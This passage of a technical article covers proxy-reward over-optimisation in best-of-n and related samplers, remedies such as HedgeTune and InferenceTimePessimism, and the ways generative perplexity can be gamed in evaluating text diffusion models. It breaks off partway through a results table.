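Limiting the KL divergence restricts how much the proxy's overestimate can grow. If the proxy's error lies within a range of width M, the average overestimate can rise above its base-model level by at most M√(KL/2). In the x − x¹⁰ example, M is 1. At n = 3 the bound is 0.46, while the actual growth is 0.14. At n = 64 the bound exceeds 1, which is more than the overestimate could grow anyway.

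The KL divergence also doesn't show whether a model has moved towards or away from outputs that the proxy overrates. In another of Wahi's examples, a shift away from an overrated output with a KL divergence of 0.28 leaves a smaller overestimate than a shift towards it with a KL divergence of 0.013. A KL limit therefore caps the possible damage but doesn't show where quality starts to fall.

### The first measured curves

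To find that point, researchers have to measure true quality at many levels of selection. Gao and colleagues did this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% of the comparisons for testing, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

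The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where R is the gain over the base model, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The α term gives the initial gain per unit of d, and the β term gives the growing loss. By Gao and colleagues' interpretation, independent random error mainly lowers α, while the scorer's failures on unfamiliar outputs mainly produce β.

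Setting the formula's slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If a proxy's peak came at a KL divergence of 1.5 (about 11 candidates), the gain would be gone at 6 (about 1,100 candidates).

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on up to 60,000, which raised the maximum KL divergence from about 6 to about 10. The formula predicted the new gold scores well, although the test covered only one kind of task.

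Several other results bear on where to stop:

- **Larger proxies and more data helped.** Both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
- **A larger generator did not reach its peak much sooner.** A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
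- **Equal KL divergence did not mean equal pressure.** Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, for both the improvement and the later decline. A safe limit for one method can therefore be wrong for another, and this probably applies to particle methods too.
- **A KL penalty worked like stopping early.** In the reinforcement learning runs, it changed how far the model moved from its starting point, but not the gold score at a given distance.

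The main limitation is that the gold model is a stand-in for human raters. The curves measure the disagreement between two reward models, both built on the GPT-3 architecture. They don't show mistakes the two models share, so human raters might see quality fall sooner.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that fine-tune a language model directly on preference data. But it isn't universal. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with small proxies of 44 million parameters, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They varied the amount of training data and, in half of the set-ups, added 25% random noise to the preference labels. Selecting with some proxies produced the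 peak, more clearly when the labels were noisy or the data scarce. Selecting with others lowered the gold score from the start. With a few, the gold score fell or stayed flat over small and medium values of n, then suddenly rose.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

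$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

This formula follows from two limits. A sampler within a KL divergence of K from the base model can improve quality by at most about √(2K) standard deviations. And M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data provide no way to identify anything better than the best of those. Once K exceeds about log M, a larger KL divergence brings no gain and adds a risk of over-optimisation.

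To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results show strongly diminishing returns to data, but they are less decisive about the exact formula, because log M explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, which were trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin.

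The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best that any sampler could do with the data. In the theoretical model, an ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so an answer with little evidence gets a score close to the overall average. Selecting by these scores does not overestimate true reward on average, because they already account for uncertainty. Real reward models are not guaranteed to score answers this way, so they can assign extreme scores to unfamiliar outputs.

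### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

A natural remedy is to measure how real quality changes with the amount of selection, and stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune for this purpose. It works with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson sampling.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. It closely approximates the tilted distribution without computing Z. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the tilted distribution by at most 0.007. This assumes that the sampler first converts the scores to percentiles, so it approximates a tilt by rank rather than by raw score.

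A good trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence doesn't guarantee good outputs, though. The true reward of best-of-Poisson is an average of the true rewards of best-of-n over various n, so it can't exceed the highest true reward that best-of-n reaches. In the x − x¹⁰ example, best-of-Poisson reaches about 0.50, compared with 0.52 for best-of-n at n = 3.

HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. It then works as follows:

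1. **Rank.** Replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the sampled outputs.
2. **Compute the slope.** For a trial setting, estimate how fast the average true reward would change if the setting rose slightly.
3. **Search.** Adjust the setting until the slope is zero, using a standard root-finding method.
4. **Round.** For best-of-n, take the nearest whole number.

For best-of-n, the slope is zero when

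$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

where r_t(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 3, for example, a small rise in n takes probability from outputs below the 72nd percentile and gives it to those above. The threshold is the point where the quality gained above that line equals the quality lost below it. For the true reward x − x¹⁰, the equation gives n = √10, or 3.16, which rounds to 3.

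Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ, and HedgeTune keeps n fixed while adjusting λ. The best λ is the one at which true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Tuning λ makes a large n less risky, because the sampler can draw many candidates and still favour high proxy scores only weakly.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy match the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where they reversed the order. They counted a choice as a success if its true reward beat that of a random summary by at least 10%. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In the tests with trained proxies, a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then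 kept quality almost flat as n grew. Where the proxy was harmful from the start, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

These gains depend on several assumptions:

- **One turning point.** The search stops where the slope is zero. With the true reward x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰, it could settle near n = 4, where quality is 0.55, although n = 1,000 would give 0.92. Soft best-of-n lacks the single-turn guarantee altogether, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability when they estimate its slope.
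- **Enough true scores at the top.** Best-of-100 returns an output from the top 1% of the ranking about 63% of the time. A sample of 100 outputs contains about one output from that range, so it says almost nothing about whether n = 100 is safe.
- **A stable relation between proxy and quality.** The experiments appear to mark each threshold on the same curve used to find it. They don't show how well a threshold carries over to new prompts, where the errors may lie elsewhere.
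- **A trustworthy source of true scores.** Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as a judge. The method then finds the best setting according to the judge, including the judge's mistakes.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, and the sampler uses the proxy afterwards. Collecting a few thousand careful ratings may therefore be practical even when rating every candidate would not be.

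### Coverage and InferenceTimePessimism

HedgeTune controls how strongly the sampler selects overall. Another remedy is to penalise large increases in the probability of individual outputs, since a sampler has to increase the probability of rare overrated outputs a great deal before they can do much harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, develop this idea, starting from a measure called coverage. For a target distribution q and a base model p,

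$$C = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If the target always returns one particular sentence that the base model produces one time in twenty, C is 20. If the target is the base model itself, C is 1. A low value therefore means that the base model already produces the desired outputs fairly often. (The name can mislead, since a large C means poor coverage.)

Coverage limits what any sampler can achieve with an imperfect scorer. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs of the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sampler and any coverage C of at least 16, there is a case where the sampler's outputs fall short of the target's quality by at least ε√C/4. With ε = 0.05 and C = 20, the shortfall in that case is at least about 0.056. More computation can't remove it, because the scorer doesn't contain the missing information.

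Best-of-n can do considerably worse than this. It can make an output at most n times as likely as before, so the scorer's mean squared error on the selected outputs can be up to n times as large, and the typical error up to √n times. Huang and colleagues show that, up to constants and for a true reward with a maximum of 1, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

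The first term falls with n because more draws give a better chance of finding a good output. The second rises because more draws also give the scorer's errors more chances to affect the choice. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be of the order of ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For a typical error ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal under a stricter condition that limits the ratio q(x)/p(x) for every output, not just on average.

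InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

This equals (C − 1)/2, so the penalty acts directly on coverage. The distribution with the best balance of proxy reward and penalty is

$$q(x) = p(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' formula), and c is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, and outputs that score below c disappear.

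In the ferry example, with β = 0.5, c is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0 for the garbled sentence, 0.81 for the timetable sentence and 0.19 for the useless sentence, "It is what it is". The average proxy reward is 1.19 and the average quality is 7.7. The tilted distribution reaches the same proxy reward at λ of about 1.6, but it gives the useless sentence a probability of 0.31, and its average quality is 6.1. The penalty can't fix a bad scorer, however. At β = 0.05, all the probability goes to the useless sentence.

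The sampler draws from this distribution in two stages, using N base-model outputs. It first finds the c for which the weights (r − c)/β, with negative values set to zero, average to one. It then applies rejection sampling, going through outputs one at a time and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the ferry example at β = 0.5, it always accepts "It is what it is", accepts the timetable sentence 47% of the time and never accepts the garbled one. It needs about four draws on average. In general, the number of draws grows as 1/β, whereas with rejection sampling from the tilted distribution it can grow exponentially.

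With the right β, the shortfall matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, quality is also guaranteed to stay at or above a certain level, however large N becomes. Huang and colleagues call this property "scaling-monotonic", but quality that starts well above the guaranteed level may still fall towards it as N grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions (MMLU). The true reward in each is whether the final answer is correct. They gave both methods up to 8,192 candidates per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on the two mathematics tests.

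| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 points for MATH, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clear exception is the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lowered accuracy and InferenceTimePessimism left it roughly unchanged. Avoiding that loss is useful, but InferenceTimePessimism couldn't improve accuracy much with a poor reward model.

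The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. A well-chosen n might have closed much of the gap. But Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks suit best-of-n. When every correct answer counts equally, the average and strict versions of coverage coincide, and best-of-n is already close to optimal. Their method should have a larger advantage when quality varies by degree, as it does in writing, but these three tests can't confirm that.

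The theoretically best β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown, so in practice practitioners have to choose β by measuring true quality on a sample, much as with HedgeTune. A poor choice of β is less harmful than a poor choice of n in one respect, because more computation can't push quality below the floor.

Both methods assume that the sampler draws complete, independent outputs from the base model. Particle samplers don't, so the best-of-n formulas don't apply to them. The most direct way to find their threshold is to run them at several values of λ and several particle counts, then compare the outputs on a trustworthy measure not used for steering.

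## What a low perplexity rewards

Most papers on text diffusion report generative perplexity as a measure of fluency, and a sampler can also use it as a reward. Text to which a language model assigns high probability tends to be grammatical, but a generator can also lower its perplexity by losing variety, and one that produces the same text every time can get the best possible score.

### The generator's entropy is part of the score

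Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts people's writing, while generative perplexity measures how well a fixed scorer predicts the model's own writing. Franca and Tong, like Pynadath and colleagues, split the score into two parts, which shows what changes when the model writes the text instead of predicting it.

Let G(x) be the probability that the generator produces the text x, and R(x) the probability that the scorer assigns to it. For texts of L tokens, the logarithm of the generative perplexity is 1/L times the average of −log R(x) over the generator's outputs. This average is the cross-entropy of G under R. Replacing −log R(x) with −log G(x) + log(G(x)/R(x)) gives

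$$-\sum_x G(x)\log R(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x G(x)\log G(x)}_{H(G)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)}$$

The first part, H(G), is the generator's entropy, which measures the variety of its outputs. It is zero for a generator that always writes the same text, and log N for one that chooses among N equally likely texts. The second part is the KL divergence of the generator from the scorer.

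Perplexity on human text likewise splits into H(P) + KL(P‖M), where P is the distribution of human text and M is the model being tested. Every model is tested on the same human text, so H(P) is constant and a lower score always means a smaller divergence. H(G), however, varies with the generator, so a lower generative perplexity may mean that the generator has moved closer to the scorer, or only that its outputs have become less varied.

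Suppose a scorer knows three weather reports, each counted as one token. It gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, "snow" 0.3 and "hail" 0.2.

| Generator | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the scorer | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| "Rain" half the time, "snow" half the time | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 2.58 |
| Always "rain" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The exact copy has no divergence but gets the worst score of the three. Always writing "rain" adds 0.69 of divergence but removes 1.03 of entropy. For any scorer that assigns unequal probabilities to texts, always writing its most likely text scores better than copying it exactly, because an average of −log R(x) can't be lower than its smallest value, which belongs to that text. Franca and Tong also show that every step from the exact copy towards this collapsed generator improves the score. In the example, a generator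 that copies the scorer half the time and otherwise writes "rain" gets a perplexity of 2.37.

The divergence barely penalises a loss of variety in long texts. Suppose a generator copies the scorer but can produce only a random 1% of the scorer's texts. Its divergence from the scorer rises by log 100, its entropy falls by about the same amount, and its generative perplexity barely changes. Its perplexity on human text would be infinite, because it gives most human texts a probability of zero.

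When a sampler steers by the average log-probability per token, (1/L) log R(x), the tilted distribution becomes

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,R(x)^{\lambda/L}$$

Strong steering therefore favours the texts that the scorer finds likeliest, and only the factor p(x) works against this.

### What the likeliest text looks like

Researchers had seen what very likely text looks like before text diffusion became popular. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages, generated continuations of up to 200 tokens with various decoding methods, and measured their perplexity under the same model. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at every position. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens that together hold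 a set share of the probability, here 95%. The last column of the table gives the share of texts that ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the continuation | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
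| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The two methods that favour high-probability text produce writing with about one-eighth the perplexity of human writing, but it often repeats itself. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. These loops arise because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model assigns to the next one. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

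A better search for probable text wouldn't help, because human text is far from the most probable. People regularly choose words that are improbable but informative. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a basic property of language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious. They recommend aiming for a perplexity close to that of human text instead of the lowest one. By that standard, a score far below the human one is a warning sign. The advice matters for diffusion models too, because GPT-2 Large is also the model most often used to score their text.

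### Small changes of temperature

Lower entropy can reduce a generator's perplexity even if the generator doesn't collapse. If the divergence stays fixed and the entropy falls by δ nats per token (the nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural), the perplexity is multiplied by e^(−δ). A fall of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 10%, and a fall of 0.3 nats by 26%.

The easiest way to lower the entropy is to lower the temperature, the number by which the sampler divides the logarithm of every token's probability before the draw. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.9, a token that was 500 times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 1,000 times less likely.

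Pynadath and colleagues compared three small diffusion models: MDLM, which fills in blanks; Duo, which starts from random words; and CANDI, which combines discrete and continuous noise. They tried three combinations of temperatures, all between 0.875 and 1. No model's temperature changed by more than 0.1, yet the perplexity rankings were entirely different.

The usual safeguard against this is to report word entropy (more often called unigram entropy) next to perplexity. For one text it is

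$$-\sum_w \hat p(w)\log \hat p(w)$$

where p̂(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w. A text that repeats a few words has a low word entropy. In human web text from the OpenWebText collection, the average is 5.43 nats, and half of the texts lie between 5.37 and 5.55. Most of the settings that Pynadath and colleagues compared gave values between 5.2 and 5.7, so the safeguard would have raised no alarm about them. The clearest exception was at eight sampling steps, where one combination put MDLM at 5.89 and Duo at 5.07.

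They propose comparing whole curves instead of single points. An experimenter runs each model at many temperatures, plots perplexity against word entropy, and compares the models where their entropies match. There may still be no overall winner. Duo had the lowest perplexity at the median word entropy of human text, while CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of human text.

### A rounding error that flattered diffusion models

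The temperature can also change without anyone noticing. Several early papers reported that masked diffusion models, given enough steps, beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this result to the precision of the random numbers in the sampler.

To draw a token, these samplers add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and pick the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which occasionally produces the very large values that rare tokens need to be picked. The distribution has no upper limit, but a computer calculates its largest values from fractions just below 1, which it stores with limited precision. This caps the values at 16.6 with 32-bit numbers and 36.7 with 64-bit numbers.

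Even a cap of 16.6 affects masked diffusion, because the method spreads the draw over many steps. With 1,000 steps, a blank has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being filled at the first step, so a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at that position has a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing there at that step. The cap cuts this chance to roughly 55% of its correct value, according to the formula that Zheng and colleagues derive. A word ten times rarer almost never appears. The effect resembles a lower temperature and grows with the number of steps.

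They confirmed the cause by generating eight texts under each of three settings, with 2,048 steps. The 32-bit sampler had a perplexity of 31.2 and a word entropy of 5.17, while the 64-bit sampler had 126.1 and 5.66. When they kept 64-bit numbers but capped the largest values, the figures fell to 28.6 and 5.12. Chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference that appears and disappears with the cap, even with only eight texts per setting. At around 50,000 steps, perplexity fell below 15, and one extreme output consisted largely of the word "lane". With the error corrected, masked diffusion models scored around 100, while autoregressive models of the same design scored below 40.

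Later researchers, including Zekri and colleagues, switched to 64-bit sampling. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, have since measured the two effects separately on one unchanged MDLM model. These are the perplexities for texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Steps | Temperature 1, 64-bit | Temperature 1, 32-bit | Temperature 0.9, 64-bit | Temperature 0.9, 32-bit |
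|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 | 338.7 | 109.8 | 102.2 |
| 64 | 154.9 | 107.6 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 21.8 |

Lower precision alone reduces perplexity by 5% at 16 steps and by 60% at 1,024, as the explanation predicts. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduces perplexity more than using 16 times as many steps. The choice of sampler can also reverse the apparent benefit of training. At four steps and a temperature of 1, a model trained 44 times longer had a perplexity 1.4 times higher than the early version's. At a temperature of 0.8, its perplexity was no longer higher.

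The sharper sampler (temperature 0.9, 32-bit) improved the text as well as its perplexity. A language model that judged the outputs without knowing their source rated the sharper sampler's higher at every number of steps, by 0.3 to 1.1 points out of 10. Four other judge models also favoured the sharper sampler, although 7 of the 20 comparisons were too close to rule out chance. Amin and colleagues explain that a lower temperature makes mismatches such as "New Angeles" rarer when masked diffusion fills several blanks at once.

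Perplexity therefore correctly showed an improvement in this case, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gain. It fell by a factor of 3.5 to 4.9, while judged quality rose only modestly. DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to generate text in fewer steps, had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM in matched tests, but the main judge never rated its quality higher. Its outputs often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which makes a text easier to predict without improving it.

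### Four samplers that need no training

Franca and Tong tested how far this can go by building four samplers only from counts of tokens and phrases in the training data. The samplers use neither a neural network nor the scorer. The table shows how each one produces a text of 1,024 tokens and how it scored on OpenWebText, with human text and two trained models for comparison.

| Source | Method | Perplexity | Word entropy |
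|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Autoregressive model | | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| MDLM | | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| Top-64 | Draws each token independently from the 64 most common, according to their frequency | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| Mirror-5000 | Draws the first half in the same way from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Periodic-400 | Lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again | 19.6 | 5.93 |
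| Phrase bank-5000 | Strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common | 60.7 | 4.63 |

All four beat MDLM, though none produces readable text. Periodic-400 comes close to human text in perplexity and has a higher word entropy, but its outputs are all the same list, which begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". Its word entropy is high because it uses 400 tokens almost equally often, whereas people use "the" far more often than most words.

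Periodic also did well on LM1B, a collection of news sentences that researchers cut into texts of 128 tokens. Periodic-64, which goes through its list twice, reached a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained diffusion model. Human text scores unusually badly on LM1B because its compilers shuffled the sentences, so GPT-2 can't use one sentence to predict the next. OpenWebText doesn't have this problem, but shorter Periodic lists beat human text there too. They scored between 4.7 and 7.1, with word entropies of 5.18 to 5.64, which are typical of trained models.

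The likely reason is the feedback that Holtzman and colleagues found. GPT-2 can't predict the list the first time, but it can copy earlier text. Perplexity is based on an average over the whole text, so a long, easy repetition can offset a start with very high perplexity. If GPT-2 predicted every repeated token perfectly, Periodic-400 could have a perplexity of about 2,000 on its first 400 tokens and still score 19.6 overall. Similarly, if Mirror's first half had a perplexity of 1,600 and GPT-2 predicted the copy perfectly, the overall perplexity would be 40. Top-64 works differently, since a text with only 64 possible tokens is never very surprising, even in random order.

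Subtracting the entropy H(G) from the score would leave the divergence, but researchers can't estimate H(G) for long texts. The 1,024 outputs in a typical test are nearly all different, so a simple estimate comes out the same whether the generator can produce thousands of texts or billions. Franca and Tong tried a substitute that measures how much the token at each position varies between outputs. Dividing the perplexity by the exponential of this measure removes Periodic's advantage, because its tokens never vary between outputs. But Mirror then scores better than every trained diffusion model, because copying the first half of a text makes the second half predictable without reducing the variety at any single position.

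### What perplexity is good for

These samplers are deliberate attacks, and ordinary models rarely behave like them. Franca and Tong also asked language models to compare pairs of texts. Among their 12 trained generators, the rankings by perplexity and by Nemotron, the most decisive of these judges, had a correlation of 0.90. When they included the four artificial samplers, the correlation fell to 0.46. As long as nobody exploits the score, perplexity is a fairly good guide to fluency and takes little compute.

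The agreement is limited even among trained models. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the 12, at 19.3, and Nemotron ranked it third, but nine human raters, who saw only the first 35 words of each text, ranked it ninth. One of its outputs repeats a block of political headlines within a few lines. Each model appeared in only 40 to 50 human comparisons, so CoBit-M's exact human ranking is uncertain. Still, a language model used as a judge may share some of the scorer's bias towards familiar text.

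Perplexity is most useful for spotting broken text from weak models or samplers run for too few steps. MDLM's outputs at 16 steps had a perplexity of 358, and the judge in Amin and colleagues' study rejected 13% of them as unusable. The sharper sampler lowered the perplexity to 102 and the rejection rate to 7%. On LM1B, the model RDLM scored 320, and its sample text is barely readable, with phrases such as "pass ingredient7 361". Human text scores far lower, so a perplexity in the hundreds is good evidence that something is wrong with the text.

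An improvement in perplexity is also informative when entropy stays the same, because the generator with the lower perplexity must then have the smaller divergence from the scorer. Zekri and colleagues report that their masked model, with 64 steps, had a lower perplexity than a standard masked model that used up to 1,024 steps, at nearly the same word entropy. Inferring that their model is closer to human text assumes that GPT-2 is a good stand-in for human text and that word entropy ranks generators in the same order as full entropy. The second assumption fails for Periodic, which has the highest word entropy in the test but a full entropy of zero. It is more plausible for trained models but still needs checking.

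When the entropy does fall, a second measure can help interpret the result. Fathi, Scholak and Noël (2025), in *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation*, tested a sampler that can replace words it has already placed. It cut perplexity from 129.5 to 44.0, while word entropy fell from 5.50 to 5.18. A fall of 0.32 nats would by itself explain a reduction to about 94. The rest of the reduction could still come from a loss of variety that word entropy misses. But the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a whole collection of outputs resembles a collection of human texts, also rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Together, the two results make a real improvement much more likely than perplexity alone would.

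Some recent papers add a direct check for repetition. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity together with word entropy and the share of four-word sequences that a text repeats. In one set of tests, it marks any result with a word entropy below 5 as low in diversity and excludes it when choosing the best score. The repetition check would expose both Periodic-400 and Mirror, since each repeats roughly half of its text or more. But all three measures score each text separately, so a generator that returned the same well-written article on every run would pass them all.

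## One text model steered by different rewards

Singhal and colleagues steered the same text models by perplexity and by an acceptability classifier, with the same prompts and sampler, and measured every result on both scores. Steering by perplexity reduced variety considerably, while steering by acceptability reduced it only a little. Steering by either score also improved the other, but by less than half as much as steering by that other score directly.

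### What the acceptability classifier can detect

The classifier in this experiment is RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, further trained on CoLA. About 70% of CoLA's example sentences are acceptable. Most of the others contain a single flaw, because linguists write them to isolate one rule of grammar. The flaw may be a wrong verb form ("Maryann should leaving"), a faulty structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or a word that doesn't suit its verb ("Kim persuaded it to rain").

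Warstadt and colleagues left out of CoLA sentences that break only schoolbook rules, such as the one against ending with a preposition, and sentences with impossible words, such as "arrivable". They also replaced rare words with common ones and completed any fragments. A classifier trained on CoLA therefore has no training examples of invented words or of text that breaks off. Small diffusion models can produce invented words, and a fixed length of 50 tokens often cuts a text off mid-sentence.

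The corpus doesn't cover how one sentence relates to the next. In the text "The ferry leaves at nine. My uncle was a bishop. The ferry leaves at ten.", all three sentences are grammatical, so the text deserves a high score by CoLA's standards, although it changes the subject and contradicts itself. The training doesn't cover relevance to a prompt either.

The labels also contain errors. When Warstadt and colleagues took a majority vote among their five linguistics students, it contradicted the published label for 13% of the sentences. They attributed up to two percentage points of this to mistakes in converting scanned pages to text, and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. Individual students agreed with the majority 93% of the time, more often than the majority agreed with the labels.

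In the 2018 experiments, neural networks learned much of what they could from CoLA with only 300 of its 8,551 training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the networks mainly learned from CoLA how to use knowledge of grammar they had already gained from ordinary text. The same is probably true of RoBERTa, so its acceptability score may partly reflect how usual a sentence is, as perplexity does. The best 2018 network was also less accurate on sentences from publications outside its training set (73%, compared with 77%). RoBERTa is a stronger model, but machine-written text differs from linguists' examples much more than those publications differ from one another.

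### A reward with a ceiling

An acceptability score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If a text's score rises from p to p′, its weight in the sampler is multiplied by exp(λ(p′ − p)). With λ = 10, the setting in this experiment, equal-looking improvements have very different effects:

| Change in acceptability | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 55 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.1 |

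If the reward were the logarithm of the probability, the last two figures would be almost the same. The score has saturated once every particle scores above 0.95. No particle can then have more than 1.65 times the weight of another, so the sampler chooses among them nearly at random.

If the reward is the negative logarithm of perplexity, a fall in perplexity from 8 to 4 raises the reward as much as a fall from 80 to 40, so the sampler keeps pushing towards more predictable text long after the text has become fluent.

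Even when scores saturate, the sampler still returns the highest-scoring particle at the end, however small its lead. But a difference between 0.997 and 0.998 is probably an accident of the classifier, so selecting on it is unlikely to push all the outputs in the same direction.

### The experiment

Singhal and colleagues steered two small text diffusion models. SSD-LM has 355 million parameters and writes in blocks of 25 tokens. It gradually turns continuous scores for all the words in its vocabulary into definite choices. MDLM, the masked model from the earlier examples, has 170 million parameters. Singhal and colleagues had each model write 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each of 15 prompts and averaged the results over three random seeds, which makes about 900 texts per setting.

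The sampler was Feynman-Kac steering with four particles and the difference potential. It used one of three rewards:

- **GPT-2 perplexity**, which depends on how well GPT-2 predicts each token from all the earlier ones.
- **Trigram perplexity**, from a much simpler model that predicts each token from the previous two, using counts from a very large collection of text.
- **Acceptability**, from the RoBERTa classifier.

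Singhal and colleagues then measured all the outputs by acceptability, by Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, and by perplexity under GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Perplexity under GPT2-XL is a poor independent measure of text steered by perplexity under GPT-2, because OpenAI built both models to the same design and trained them on the same web pages. Acceptability is no better as an independent measure of text steered by acceptability. The more informative results are the acceptability of the texts steered by perplexity and the perplexity of the texts steered by acceptability.

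### SSD-LM: predictable text and grammatical text

The table includes GPT2-medium, an autoregressive model of the same size as SSD-LM, for comparison.

| Model and sampler | Reward | Perplexity | Acceptability | Dist-1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | None | 14.1 | 87.6 | 54/89/94 |
| SSD-LM | None | 23.2 | 68.3 | 46/83/92 |
| SSD-LM, ten times the steps | None | 18.8 | 76.6 | 46/81/90 |
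| SSD-LM, four particles | GPT-2 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 40/73/86 |
| SSD-LM, four particles | Trigram | 14.1 | 77.4 | 41/76/88 |
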